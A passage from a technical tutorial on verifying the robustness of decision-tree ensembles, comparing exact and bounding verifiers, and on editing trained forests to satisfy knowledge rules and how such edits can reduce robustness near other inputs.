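| B, B, A | f1 > 0.5, f2 > 0.6 | 2 | no | yes |

In the ball of size 0.25, no clique has more than one vote for B, so the prediction stays A. In the ball of size 0.31, two cliques have a majority for B. Binary search between these sizes converges to 0.3.

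The time needed to list all cliques grows at most as the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d, where K is the number of trees, n is the number of leaves per tree and d is the number of features. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each, n^K is about 10¹⁵⁰, but with only two features, (2Kn)^d is about 41 million, which a computer can handle easily. Exact verification is therefore feasible for ensembles with very few features, even if they have many trees. For an image with 784 pixels, both limits are too large to be useful.

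### Merging trees in groups

For larger problems, Chen and colleagues divide the trees into small groups and list the cliques within each group instead of across the whole ensemble. The shared part of several boxes is also a box, so each small clique can act as a single leaf in a new, smaller graph. Adding up the highest score in each group gives an upper limit on the ensemble's score. If the label would stay the same even at that limit, the prediction is certified for the whole ball. Otherwise the result is "unknown", and the method can merge the groups again to tighten the limit.

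In the example forest, a vote for B counts as +1 and a vote for A as −1, so a positive sum means B. Within the ball of size 0.25, T1 and T3 can each vote B, but T2 can only vote A. Without merging, the upper limit on the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = +1, so B cannot be ruled out. Merging T1 with T3 shows that they cannot both vote B for the same input, so their combined votes sum to at most 0. The upper limit on the whole sum falls to 0 − 1 = −1, which proves that the prediction stays A throughout the ball.

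The lower bound on r* depends on which trees the method merges. Merging T1 with T3 raises it to the exact value, 0.3. If the method merges T1 with T2 instead, the pair reaches 0 and T3 adds 1, so the limit stays at +1 and the lower bound stays at 0.2, the same as without merging. The method doesn't search for the most useful groups in advance.

Chen and colleagues also tried a refinement that checks overlaps between neighbouring groups before adding up the scores. On HIGGS, this raised the bound from 79% to 82% of r* but increased the time per input from 1.29 to 22.1 seconds.

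With more than two classes, verification tools compare the predicted class with each rival in turn. For each pair, they combine the trees of both classes, reverse the signs of one class's leaf values and treat the result as a two-class problem. The smallest bound over all rivals is the bound for the input.

The argument works for any box, not only a ball around an input. A knowledge rule also defines a box, so the same method can check whether an ensemble gives the required label everywhere in that box.

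### The 2019 comparison

Chen and colleagues compared the clique method with the exact program on boosted models. The table lists four of them, with features scaled to the range 0 to 1 and times per input:

| Dataset | Trees | Exact r* | Time for r* | Clique bound | Time for bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 0.049 | 0.061 s | 0.042 | 0.018 s |
| Forest cover type | 80 | 0.028 | 355 s | 0.022 | 3.39 s |
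| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 200 | 0.011 | 367 s | 0.011 | 5.14 s |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 300 | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.29 s |

On HIGGS, the clique method was about 3,000 times faster than the exact program, and its bound was roughly 79% of the exact value. The percentage is approximate because the clique bounds are averages over 500 inputs, while Chen and colleagues ran the exact program on only 50 because it was so slow on the larger models.

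On the handwritten digits, an attack that used only the predicted labels found an average distance of 0.070, over six times the exact average of 0.011. On a scale of 255 brightness levels, the attack's result implied that the prediction would stay the same under a change of about 18 levels per pixel, but a change of about 3 could alter it. The lower bound agreed with the exact distance, r*, to three decimal places.

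These figures date from 2019 and reflect the hardware and solvers of that time. Exact programs were impractical for computing verified accuracy because, at 68 minutes per input, a test set of 10,000 inputs would take more than a year on one machine. For a digit model trained for robustness, the clique method took 12.6 seconds per image and gave a verified accuracy of 78% at ε = 0.2.

### Splitting the ball into smaller boxes

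Another approach starts with the whole ball and splits it into pieces until it can decide each one. The original version of VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles) goes through the trees one by one, splitting the current box along the leaves of each and dropping empty pieces immediately. After the last tree, each remaining piece has a single output, and VoTE checks whether that output is acceptable.

*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* reports that this works for data with few features. It also describes a shortcut that bounds the output by adding up the trees' lowest leaf values for the lower limit and their highest leaf values for the upper limit, much like the summed bound in the previous section.

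Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani combined the shortcut with the splitting in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*. For each box, the tool first computes a range for the output. If the range proves that the label is right or wrong throughout the box, the tool returns "pass" or "fail". Otherwise it marks the box "unsure", splits it along the leaves of one more tree and checks each piece the same way. Every piece eventually gets a "pass" or "fail", because a box that has been split along every tree has exactly one output.

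In one case study, the new version checked 3,000 inputs in 2 seconds, compared with 1,637 seconds for the old version. The forest had 25 trees of depth 15 and predicted collisions between two vehicles from six measurements. For handwritten digits, the new version could handle changes to all 784 pixels at once, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani still had to abort the runs on forests of 75 trees after seven hours. In one of the slower experiments, a single image took 34% of the total time.

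The tool silva follows a similar procedure but derives it from abstract interpretation, a method for analyzing computer programs. Abstract interpretation runs a program on a description of a whole set of inputs, such as a box, instead of on a single input. The description may include extra cases but must never leave any out. Ranzato and Zanella (2020) proved in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that silva is sound and complete for ordinary trees. Sound means that it never certifies a ball that contains a changed prediction, and complete means that, given enough time, it certifies every ball that doesn't. Completeness requires the description to match the tests exactly. A box does this for tests on one feature, but not for a test such as "f1 + f2 ≤ 1", which cuts the space diagonally.

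On the example forest, silva would start with the ball of size 0.25 and find that up to two trees might vote B. Both labels would still be possible, so it would split the ball at f1 = 0.5, the threshold of T1. Only T3 can vote B in the part with f1 ≤ 0.5, and only T1 can in the part with f1 > 0.5. Both parts therefore keep the label A, which completes the proof after one split.

If silva finds a box in which every input has a label different from the original, it returns the whole box as a set of counterexamples. It counts a tie as a change of label. In one of Ranzato and Zanella's examples, a forest correctly classifies an image as a 7, but changes of one brightness level give 2 and 7 equal scores. Under a rule that resolves ties in favour of 7, the altered image would still be classified as a 7. Two tools can therefore give different results for the same input because they treat ties differently.

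Ranzato and Zanella compared silva with the improved VoTE on 10,000 handwritten digits, with changes of one brightness level per pixel. For a forest of 50 trees with depth 10, silva took 4,353 seconds and VoTE took 7,704. For 100 boosted trees with depth 10, silva took 147 seconds and VoTE took 974. The comparison is imperfect because each tool ran on its own newly trained models. The shares of correct and robust images also differed by up to 3.6 percentage points between the tools, and Ranzato and Zanella could not explain why.

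Even a complete proof depends on how the software does arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so a sum close to zero may change sign if the software adds the trees' outputs in a different order or stores more digits. VoTE uses 32-bit numbers and does the calculation in the same way as the library that trained the model. For a random forest, this means adding up the outputs before dividing by the number of trees. Another library might divide each output before adding, so a certificate for one doesn't automatically hold for the other.

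### Veritas: bounds from above and below

A step in merging trees in groups may take a lot of computation and improve nothing, as the merger of T1 with T2 did. The method also allows only a few steps. Merging groups in pairs takes seven rounds for 100 trees, and each round can be exponentially harder than the one before. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, replaced these large steps with many small ones in a tool called Veritas.

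Veritas builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time. For each partial combination it computes

f = g + h,

where g is the sum of the scores of the leaves so far, and h is the most that the remaining trees could add. For each remaining tree, h takes the highest score among the leaves that overlap all the leaves already chosen. Since h never underestimates, no completion of the partial combination can score more than f. Veritas always extends the partial combination with the highest f. That highest value is also an upper bound on the score of the whole ensemble, so a bound is available at any moment.

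Take the example forest again, with +1 for B and −1 for A, in the ball of size 0.25. Before Veritas has chosen any leaf, the bound is +1, the same as in the clique method without merging. It then tries both leaves of T1:

- If T1 votes B, T2 and T3 must both vote A, so f = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.
- If T1 votes A, T2 must vote A and T3 could vote B, so f = −1 − 1 + 1 = −1.

The highest value is now −1, which proves that the label stays A. Veritas found the conflict between T1 and T3 in one step, even though T2 comes between them, because h checks the chosen leaves against every remaining tree.

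To get a lower bound on the highest score, Veritas temporarily gives h less weight. The search then tends to extend nearly complete combinations first, so it reaches a full one sooner. A full combination corresponds to a real input, so the ensemble can produce its score. If that score changes the label, Veritas has found a counterexample. As the search continues, the two bounds approach each other and eventually meet.

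An upper bound on the score that stays below zero gives a lower bound on r*, while a full combination with a score above zero gives an upper bound on r*.

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the clique method on a digit model with 50 boosted trees of depth 5. They ran 1,260 searches for the nearest image with a chosen wrong label, which required 12,600 bounds on the score. Veritas gave a tighter bound every time. This led to a better lower bound on r* in 15.5% of the searches, and both methods gave the same one in the rest. Veritas proved that its radius was exact in 99% of the searches. In 59% of the calculations, it reached the clique method's best bound more than 1,000 times faster than the clique method did.

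Larger regions are harder to check than a small ball around one input, because the ball excludes most of the leaves from the start. Devos and colleagues also searched for the highest output of an ensemble under random restrictions on its features, with up to 500 trees and 30 seconds for each problem. Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as the clique method. But on a version of HIGGS, in nearly a third of the problems where Veritas ran out of time, the gap between its bounds was wider than half the upper bound.

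### How model size and training affect the time

In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) measured how long exact verification takes for different models. They used the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues with the open-source solver SCIP on six datasets, including credit records and card fraud.

The first experiment varied the size of random forests, from 5 to 125 trees and from depth 3 to depth 9. The solver's running time grew exponentially, or at least as a high power, with both the number and depth of the trees. Using a tenth of the trees made verification 10 to more than 1,000 times faster.

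They then compared eight training methods, some designed for robustness, and tuned each for both accuracy and robustness. Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset. Within one dataset, the slowest method took about 100 times as long as the fastest. Ordinary boosted trees were among the quickest to verify, and ordinary random forests took about ten times as long. Forests trained with Groot, a fast method that accounts for possible perturbations when choosing each split, took about as long to verify as ordinary forests. Verifying a Groot forest took 10 to 100 times longer than training it.

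The 68-minute problem of 2019 may persist despite these times, because Gerlach and colleagues checked one fixed ball size per dataset, which can be much easier than finding r*, and limited each dataset to 10,000 records. They also warn that the tuned models differed in depth and number of trees. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between training methods comes from the methods themselves and how much from the size of the resulting models.

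Earlier measurements support the idea that training affects verification time even when the maximum size is fixed. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* compares two forests for the vehicle data, each with 25 trees and a maximum depth of 20. VoTE took 2,520 seconds to verify the forest trained on the original data and 53,387 seconds to verify the one trained with added noise. The original forest was probably faster to verify because many of its branches stopped well before the maximum depth, leaving fewer combinations to check.

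Boosted trees are not always faster to verify. Ranzato and Zanella also tested silva on 10,000 electric motor measurements, each with one of 11 possible labels. Verification took 213 seconds for a forest of 30 trees with depth 10 and 24,699 seconds for 30 boosted trees with depth 7. The average time can also be a poor guide to how long a single input will take. With 25 boosted trees of depth 7, silva settled 99.79% of the inputs in under 30 seconds each, but one input took about 23 minutes.

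### When the time runs out

All of these methods can give an exact answer if they have enough time and memory. They differ in what they can still report if they have to stop early:

| Method | After a full run | After an early stop |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | exact r*, or yes or no for one ball | a lower bound on r*, and an upper bound if it has found a changed prediction; "unknown" for any ball size that these bounds don't settle |
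| SMT encoding | yes or no | "unknown" for any part of the ball still open |
| Clique method | yes or no, once it has merged all trees | a certificate or "unknown" |
| VoTE | yes or no | "unknown" |
| silva | yes or no | "unknown" |
| Veritas | yes or no | a certificate, a changed prediction or "unknown" |

An "unknown" result is not evidence that the prediction can change. In the example forest, the clique method returns "unknown" for the ball of size 0.25 if it stops after merging T1 with T2, even though the prediction is the same throughout that ball.

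When a verifier can't decide some inputs in a test set, the share of robust inputs is known only as a range. Ranzato and Zanella ran silva with a limit of one second per image on a forest of 50 trees with depth 25, which classified 96.5% of the digits correctly. Between 41.5% and 44.5% of the digits were both classified correctly and robust to a change of one brightness level. The verified accuracy is the lower end, 41.5%.

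## How a knowledge rule is written into a trained ensemble

Huang and colleagues developed a retraining edit and a white-box edit to correct an ensemble when a verifier finds that it breaks a knowledge rule.

An edit must keep clean accuracy about the same, within a tolerance the editor chooses, and must make the rule hold always. To measure the second requirement, Huang and colleagues take each test input, move every feature that lies outside its interval in the rule to the nearest permitted value, and count how often the edited ensemble returns the rule's label. Under the bank investigators' rule, for example, the payment (5, 4) would become (6, 5). The result has to be 100%, but even then the test covers only the altered inputs. A guarantee for the whole box has to come from the paths of the trees.

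### Sorting the paths of a tree

For a given rule, each path from the root of a tree to a leaf is of one of three kinds:

- An unrelated path tests none of the rule's features.
- A consistent path tests at least one of them, and some inputs in the rule's box can follow it.
- A contradicting path tests at least one of them, and no input in the rule's box can follow it.

Inputs in the rule's box can therefore follow only unrelated or consistent paths. If all of these end in the rule's label, the tree satisfies the rule for every input. Huang and colleagues call an unrelated or consistent path "unlearned" if it ends in a different label, and both of their methods try to eliminate such paths.

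They demonstrate this on the iris tree with the rule that a flower with sepal width 2.5 and petal width 0.7 is a versicolor. The tree has eight paths:

| Path | Label | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| petal length ≤ 2.6 | setosa | unrelated, unlearned |
| petal length in (2.6, 4.95], petal width ≤ 1.65 | versicolor | consistent |
| petal length > 4.95, petal width ≤ 1.55 | virginica | consistent, unlearned |
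| five other paths, all with petal width > 1.55 | versicolor or virginica | contradicting |

A flower that matches the rule can currently get any of the three labels, depending on its petal length. The edit has to deal with the setosa path and the virginica path in the third row.

### The retraining edit

The retraining edit repeats four steps:

1. Find the unlearned paths of the tree.
2. For each one, pick a random training record that follows it, change a copy of the record so that it matches the rule, and give the copy the rule's label.
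3. Add these copies to the training data.
4. Grow the tree again.

It stops when no unlearned paths remain or after a maximum number of rounds. In a random forest, each tree trains on its own random sample of the data. The altered copies go in after the sampling, so they always reach the trees that need them.

In the iris example, the retrained tree satisfies the rule, but retraining also changes other predictions. The root now tests petal width at 0.65 instead of petal length at 2.6, and the virginica path has a new test at petal width 1.05. Before the edit, the tree classified a flower with petal length 5 and petal width 0.9 as virginica. It now classifies that flower as versicolor, whatever its sepal width.

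Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, applied the method to a larger problem: recognizing activities such as walking or sitting from 561 measurements by a smartphone's motion sensors. Writing a rule on three features into a single tree took 44.3 seconds and required 184 altered examples in addition to about 7,200 training records. The tree then gave the rule's label to every altered test input.

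The method can fail because new data can change a tree's structure and create new unlearned paths. Coste-Marquis and Marquis (2023), in *Rectifying Binary Classifiers*, point out that a retrained decision tree may even misclassify the newly added corrected record. The tree satisfies the rule throughout the box if the method stops because no unlearned paths remain, but it may still break the rule for some inputs if the method runs out of rounds.

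### The white-box edit

Suppose the example forest has to satisfy the rule

f1 ∈ [0.7, 0.8] and f2 ∈ [0.4, 0.5] ⇒ B.

At (0.75, 0.45), T1 votes B, but T2 and T3 vote A, so the forest breaks the rule. T1 needs no edit, because its only path for inputs in the rule's box already ends in B. T2 has one unlearned path, f2 ≤ 0.6, which ends in A.

The white-box edit picks one of the rule's features, say f2, and inserts two tests and a new leaf above the old one:

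- If f2 ≤ 0.4, the input continues to the old leaf, A.
- If 0.4 < f2 ≤ 0.5, it goes to the new leaf, B.
- If f2 > 0.5, it continues to the old leaf, A.

The unlearned path has become three paths, one with the rule's label and two that contradict the rule. Inputs in the rule's box can no longer reach the old leaf through this part of the tree, except at f2 = 0.4, which the rule includes but the new leaf's box does not. The editor therefore has to set the lower threshold slightly below 0.4. The calculations below ignore this difference.

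The tests can also go higher up in a tree, where one insertion can fix several unlearned paths at once. The algorithm moves from the leaf of an unlearned path towards the root, then picks one of the nodes it has passed at random. It can move up to a node only if every path through that node is unlearned, because otherwise the insertion would also alter paths that need no change. At least one of the rule's features must also be absent from the tests below the node, and the insertion must use such a feature. Otherwise the tree could contain branches that no input can reach, such as a test for f2 > 0.5 below a branch for f2 ≤ 0.4.

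Each unlearned path gets only one insertion, so a rule adds at most two levels to a tree's depth. The number of nodes can grow by more, because both outer branches lead to the old part of the tree, and a strict tree structure needs a separate copy of it for each branch.

For single trees trained on handwritten digits, Huang and colleagues report averages of 3,130 unlearned paths and only 3.6 insertions. This is surprisingly few insertions, since each can only sit above a group made up entirely of unlearned paths, so almost all of the 3,130 paths would have to fall into three or four such groups.

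### Why a majority of trees is enough

In a forest of n trees, the editor only has to make the smallest majority, ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 trees, satisfy the rule. These trees outvote the others on every input in the rule's box. In the example forest, two trees are enough, so T1 and the edited T2 determine the label and T3 can keep voting A.

*Silas* (2019), which describes a tool that verifies each tree separately, notes that an ensemble satisfies a requirement if every tree does, but can also satisfy it when some trees don't, because the other trees outvote them.

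If only a bare majority of the trees is edited, changing one of them later could break the rule. When all the unedited trees vote against the rule's label, the margin inside the box is one vote in a forest with an odd number of trees and two votes in one with an even number.

The edit to T2 used only f2, although the rule also restricts f1. A tree that returns B whenever f2 lies between 0.4 and 0.5 still satisfies the full rule, because every input that meets both conditions meets the one on f2. Huang and colleagues use such partial rules to limit the size of the trees, since testing every feature in the rule would add two levels per feature.

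However, a partial rule applies to more inputs than the full one. The edited T2 votes B throughout the strip 0.4 < f2 ≤ 0.5. Within that strip, the forest's label changes to B wherever T1 or T3 also votes B, which is where f1 > 0.5 or f1 ≤ 0.2. If both features range from 0 to 1, the edit changes the label on 7% of the input space, while the rule's box covers only 1%. The edit can also reduce the distance from inputs outside the box to the nearest change of label. Testing both features in T2 would limit the label change to the rule's box, but would require four extra levels instead of two.

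In a large forest, using different features in different trees limits these unwanted changes. Suppose a rule has three features and the editor changes 101 of 200 trees, using each feature in about a third of them. An input that matches the rule in only one feature can gain about 34 votes for the rule's label. With two classes, this reduces the original label's lead by up to 68 votes, so the label stays the same if the lead was larger. If all 101 edited trees used the same feature, they would outvote the other 99 for every input that matches the rule in that feature.

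### Accuracy and rule satisfaction on six datasets

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on six datasets and repeated each experiment 20 times with random rules. To make a rule, they picked some features at random, gave each a random value from its range in the training data and chose a random label. These are the average results for one rule in a random forest. Sensorless contains measurements from electric motors, and "rule satisfied before" is the share of altered test inputs that already had the rule's label:

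| Dataset | Trees | Rule satisfied before | Clean accuracy: original | Retrained | White-box | Time: retraining | Time: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 100 | 36.4% | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.12 s | 0.06 s |
| Breast cancer | 200 | 47.5% | 0.952 | 0.951 | 0.952 | 1.5 s | 0.6 s |
| RNA sequences | 100 | 30.5% | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.961 | 383 s | 49 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 200 | 9.6% | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 15,261 s | 1,831 s |
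| Sensorless | 200 | 9.2% | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 1,001 s | 173 s |
| Microsoft malware | 300 | 56.2% | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.710 | 1,289 s | 489 s |

After either edit, every forest gave the rule's label to all the altered test inputs. Retraining took about four and a quarter hours on the handwritten digits, compared with half an hour for the white-box edit. Retraining also lowered the accuracy of a single tree trained on the iris data from 0.956 to 0.948. Over 500 further runs per dataset, accuracy varied much less in forests than in single trees.

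The unchanged accuracy shows only that the edit's side effects were small. A rule that fixes several features at exact random values applies to almost no real test records, so it can hardly affect clean accuracy in any other way. The experiment doesn't show how accuracy would change under a broad rule such as the bank investigators', which covers a sizeable part of the data.

The methods differ more when there are several rules. On Sensorless, the share of altered test inputs with the required label fell steadily for the retraining edit:

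| Number of rules | Satisfied: retraining | Satisfied: white-box | Time: retraining | Time: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1,001 s | 173 s |
| 3 | 98.5% | 100% | 3,138 s | 405 s |
| 5 | 92.2% | 100% | 6,225 s | 816 s |
| 7 | 92.1% | 100% | 12,839 s | 4,878 s |
| 9 | 88.9% | 100% | 21,024 s | 16,583 s |

With nine rules, retraining changed clean accuracy by 0.0012, while the white-box edit changed it by 0.00002. On the malware data, retraining still satisfied nine rules on 99.8% of the altered inputs, so the decline depends heavily on the dataset.

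The white-box edit loses much of its speed advantage as rules accumulate. It also makes the trees deeper, by up to 18 levels for nine rules, which can slow later verification. Retraining keeps the trees within their original depth limit.

Huang and colleagues also pruned the trees after adding the rule, removing branches that contribute little to accuracy on a separate set of data. The white-box forests still satisfied the rule on every altered test input, while the share for the retrained Sensorless forest dropped to 88.6%.

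### Boosted trees and regression trees

Huang and colleagues tested only random forests, but argue that both methods also work for boosted trees because the trees have the same form. The new tests can be added to a boosted tree in the same way, but the majority argument no longer holds, because one unedited leaf with a large score can outweigh several edited ones.

For a rule that requires the positive label, the summed bound from the section on perturbations gives a sufficient condition. Vₖ now contains the leaves of the edited tree k whose boxes meet the rule's box instead of the ball. With a starting value of zero, the rule holds if

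Σₖ min {vᵢ : i ∈ Vₖ} > 0.

An editor can meet this condition by giving the new leaves large enough scores. But with a partial rule, these scores also apply to inputs that match only one of the rule's features. Putting the tests for all the features in the same tree is safer, because the large score then applies only inside the rule's box.

Retraining is also harder to confine to a few trees, because when one boosted tree changes, the later trees no longer fit the errors they were grown to correct. Huang and colleagues instead suggest adding more altered examples during training until the model fits them.

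Regression trees predict a number instead of a label, so the rule must require an output within a small interval, from y to y + ε. A forest of regression trees averages its outputs, so editing only a majority of the trees isn't enough. If two trees return 10 and a third returns 40, the average is 20. Huang and colleagues therefore edit all the trees, because the average is sure to lie in the interval when every output does.

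### Later methods for editing with rules

Coste-Marquis and Marquis take a stricter approach, which they call rectification. The edited classifier must give the required label to every input that the rules cover and keep the original label for every other input. For two classes, they prove that only one classifier meets their conditions. If P(x) means that the rules require the positive label for x, N(x) that they require the negative label, and F(x) that the original classifier returns the positive label, the new classifier returns the positive label exactly when

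P(x) or (F(x) and not N(x)).

This assumes that the rules never contradict each other. If they require both labels for the same input, the original label stays.

The white-box edit of T2 fails this test because it changes the label on 7% of the input space for a rule that covers 1%. *PyXAI* (2024) describes a Python library that includes algorithms for correcting tree models. According to *Rectification for Random Forests* in CRIL's documentation, the library rectifies every tree in the forest, not just a majority. In the example forest, all three trees would then vote B inside the rule's box and keep their old votes everywhere else.

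Coste-Marquis and Marquis show that rectification takes polynomial time for single trees, random forests and boosted trees if the rules are expressed as a decision tree. According to CRIL's *Rectification for Boosted Trees*, however, the software supports only two-class trees and forests, and support for boosted trees is still in development.

In *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025) searched the data for rules with no counterexamples and used rectification to write them into random forests. Accuracy rose on 12 of 13 datasets, usually slightly but sometimes by more than 10%. They also showed that an editor can add the rules one at a time, provided no two rules require different labels for the same input. Because these rules fit the data, the gains are weak evidence of how rules that contradict the data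 would affect accuracy.

Other methods change the training data or correct the model's output. *FROTE* works with different kinds of model, but like other retraining methods it relies on the model to learn the rule. *Rule Mining for Correcting Classification Models* (2023) uses if-then rules to find regions where a trained model tends to be wrong and adjusts the model's scores there. *LLM Meeting Decision Trees on Tabular Data* (2025) starts from rules that a large language model helped refine. Adding such a rule to the ensemble as one more tree would dilute its effect, so the method trains small models to correct the ensemble's output for inputs the rule covers. With either output correction, a certificate for the original trees may not hold for the combined model, because the correction can change the label after the trees have produced their scores.

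## Why an edit can weaken robustness near other inputs

Suppose an edit has succeeded, so that every input in the rule's box, K, now gets the label y. Take any input x that has a different label. Moving each feature listed in the rule to the nearest value in its interval, and leaving all the other features alone, turns x into an input in K, which has the label y. The prediction must therefore change within that distance:

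r*(x) ≤ dist(x, K) = maxᵢ max(lᵢ − xᵢ, xᵢ − uᵢ, 0), where i runs over the features in the rule.

The argument depends only on the labels inside K, so it holds for voting and boosted ensembles and for any editing method. The payment (5, 4) is at distance 1 from the box in the bank investigators' rule, so any edit that makes the rule hold lowers r* at that payment from 3 to at most 1.

The number of features that must change is at most the number in the rule. The backdoor that turns digits into an 8 requires four pixels near the corner, which are usually black, to become almost white. The L-infinity distance to K is therefore close to 1, and the bound is nearly useless. But an attacker needs to change only 4 of 784 pixels, so every image with another label is now close to a change of prediction in L0 distance, the number of changed features.

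### From 0.30 to 0.10 in the example forest

In the forest of three one-test trees, r* at x = (0.3, 0.3) is 0.30. Let the new rule be

f2 ∈ (0.40, 0.45] ⇒ B,

and let the editor write it into T1 and T2. Both trees now vote B inside this strip and vote as before outside it. At x, all three trees still vote A. But f2 only has to rise by 0.10 to reach the edge of the strip, and just beyond it T1 and T2 outvote T3. In any ball of size 0.10 or less, f2 stays at or below 0.40 and f1 stays below 0.5, so T1 and T2 both vote A. The new r* is therefore exactly 0.10.

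If both features range from 0 to 1, the edit changes the label on 5% of the input space. Another 15.5% keeps its labels but loses robustness at ε = 0.10, meaning that the prediction was constant throughout the ball around each input before the edit and no longer is. Inputs inside the strip are also fragile. None has an r* above 0.025, because the strip is 0.05 wide and has the label A on both sides.

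If the rule is correct, the loss of robustness at x is not a fault, because the old ball of size 0.30 contained inputs that should have been labeled B. Any model that satisfies the rule and labels x as A has an r* of at most 0.10 at x, which is the distance from x to K. The rule does not require r* to fall below that distance, so a larger loss cannot be justified in the same way.

### Partial rules spread the damage

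Such losses can come from partial rules, which put different features of a rule into different trees. Consider a rule on both features:

f1 ∈ (0.8, 1] and f2 ∈ (0.40, 0.45] ⇒ B.

Its box is 0.5 away from x, because f1 would have to rise from 0.3 to 0.8. The distance bound therefore allows r* to stay at 0.30.

Suppose the editor gives T1 the part about f2 and T2 the part about f1. Every input in K gets two votes for B, so the forest satisfies the rule. But T1 now votes B throughout the strip, including where f1 is small, and T3 votes B for f1 ≤ 0.2. Disagreement between T1 and T3 had kept r* at 0.30. Now both vote B at (0.2, 0.41), and points with the label B come as close to x as 0.10. No smaller change to x alters the label, since T1 and T2 both vote A as long as f2 is at most 0.40. So r* is again 0.10, because of a change in T1's votes far from the rule's box.

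The part in T2 reduces robustness even more. T1 already votes B for f1 > 0.5, so once T2 votes B for every f1 > 0.8, their two votes make the label B there for any value of f2. At (0.7, 0.1), for example, r* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, although K is 0.3 away.

The editor could instead write the whole rule into T2, using the tests f1 > 0.8, f2 > 0.40 and f2 ≤ 0.45. T1 needs no edit because it already votes B everywhere in K. An editor who assigned each tree a part of the rule in advance, without checking T1 against the full rule, would miss this. Editing only T2 leaves r* at x unchanged at 0.30.

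| Edit | T1 votes B if | T2 votes B if | Share of input space with a new label | r* at (0.3, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | f1 > 0.5 | f2 > 0.6 | – | 0.30 |
| Rule on f2, in T1 and T2 | f1 > 0.5 or f2 in (0.40, 0.45] | f2 > 0.6 or f2 in (0.40, 0.45] | 5% | 0.10 |
| Rule on both features, one part per tree | f1 > 0.5 or f2 in (0.40, 0.45] | f2 > 0.6 or f1 > 0.8 | 13% | 0.10 |
| Rule on both features, all in T2 | f1 > 0.5 | f2 > 0.6, or f1 > 0.8 and f2 in (0.40, 0.45] | 1% | 0.30 |

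The example exaggerates the problem because it has only three trees, so one changed vote is a third of the total. In a large forest with the parts spread over many trees, an input that matches one part is more likely to keep its label with a smaller vote lead than to change label.

### Lost votes

With two classes, each tree that switches away from the leading class reduces the lead by two votes. One switch therefore reduces a lead of 3 to 1, and a second changes the prediction. If an edit has already switched one tree at some input, an attacker needs to switch one fewer.

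The split version of the two-feature rule does this at (0.3, 0.42). The label there stays A, but T1 now votes B, so the lead drops from three votes to one. Before the edit, the nearest point with the label B was 0.18 away, because T2 had to switch as well as T3. Now only T3 has to switch, and it does so 0.10 away. But a smaller lead doesn't always shorten the distance. At (0.45, 0.42) the lead also drops from three to one, but T3 doesn't switch until 0.25 away, so the nearest change of label is still 0.18 away.

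Clean accuracy does not measure such losses. A correctly classified input that follows altered paths in only a few trees still counts as correct after the edit, even if its lead shrinks.

In a boosted ensemble, changing a single leaf score can reduce the top class's lead over the second. Zhao, Lao and Li (2022), in *Integrity Authentication in Tree Models*, use such edits to sign a trained model so that its owner can later detect tampering. They search the trees for inputs whose two highest class scores are almost equal. For each one, they find a leaf that none of the other chosen inputs reach and shift its score by the gap plus about 0.00001, so that the second class wins. Each shift also applies to every other input that reaches the same leaf.

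Zhao and colleagues signed models for 20 datasets, with 50, 100 and 200 rounds of boosting, and flipped the predictions for 20 inputs in each model. In 45 of the 60 models, at most one test prediction changed. They put the highest share of changed predictions at 0.08%, though their counts include 9 changes among 6,621 test inputs (0.14%) and 1 among 462 (0.22%). They attribute the changes to inputs that had a very small lead and reached several altered leaves. The leaves needed only small shifts because the chosen inputs were already close to a tie. A rule that contradicts a confident prediction needs much larger shifts.

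Predictions on the signed inputs have such a tiny lead that later changes to the model can easily change them. When Zhao and colleagues added one round of boosting to signed models for five of the datasets, between 30% and 70% of the predictions on these inputs changed. This sensitivity is intended, because the signature is meant to reveal tampering.

### Retrained trees change far from the rule

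A white-box edit changes a tree only at the inserted tests. Retraining can move any threshold, because changing an early split also changes the data used to grow the subtree below it. Huang and colleagues describe the resulting changes as "small but everywhere".

Their iris tree shows how this can reduce r*. The rule assigns versicolor to flowers with sepal width 2.5 and petal width 0.7. A flower with sepal width 3.4, petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2, in centimetres, is classified as setosa both before and after the edit. In the original tree, its label changes when petal length exceeds 2.6, so r* is 1.2. The rule's box is 0.9 away, so r* must fall to at most 0.9 after the edit. In the retrained tree, the label changes when petal width exceeds 0.65, so r* is only 0.45, half of what the rule allows.

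The same edit increases robustness for other flowers. If petal length is 2.5 and the other measurements stay the same, the distance to a change of label is 0.1 for the original tree and 0.45 for the retrained tree. Retraining can therefore lower or raise r* at inputs unrelated to the rule, and one cannot predict which from the rule or its distance from x.

The more rules there are, the more the training data change. For nine rules on the malware data, Huang and colleagues added an average of 19,875 altered copies per tree, compared with 49,000 original training records. The change in clean accuracy was still small, at 0.0058, but this is a difference between two averages, and predictions that become wrong can cancel out others that become right.

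Chung and colleagues' procedure for boosted trees lies between the two kinds of edit. It goes through each tree from the top and recalculates the best split at each node with the new examples included. It keeps the node if the best split is unchanged and otherwise regrows everything below it. Finally, it updates the leaf scores. How far the changes reach therefore depends on how high in the tree the first changed split is.

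### Two inputs share the distance between them

The distance bound compares an input with a whole box. A similar bound applies to any two inputs x and z with different predictions, in any classifier:

r*(x) + r*(z) ≤ ‖x − z‖∞.

If x and z have different labels, r*(x) + r*(z) cannot be larger than the distance between x and z. If it were, some point on the line from x to z would be less than r*(x) from x and less than r*(z) from z. That point would need both labels, which is impossible.

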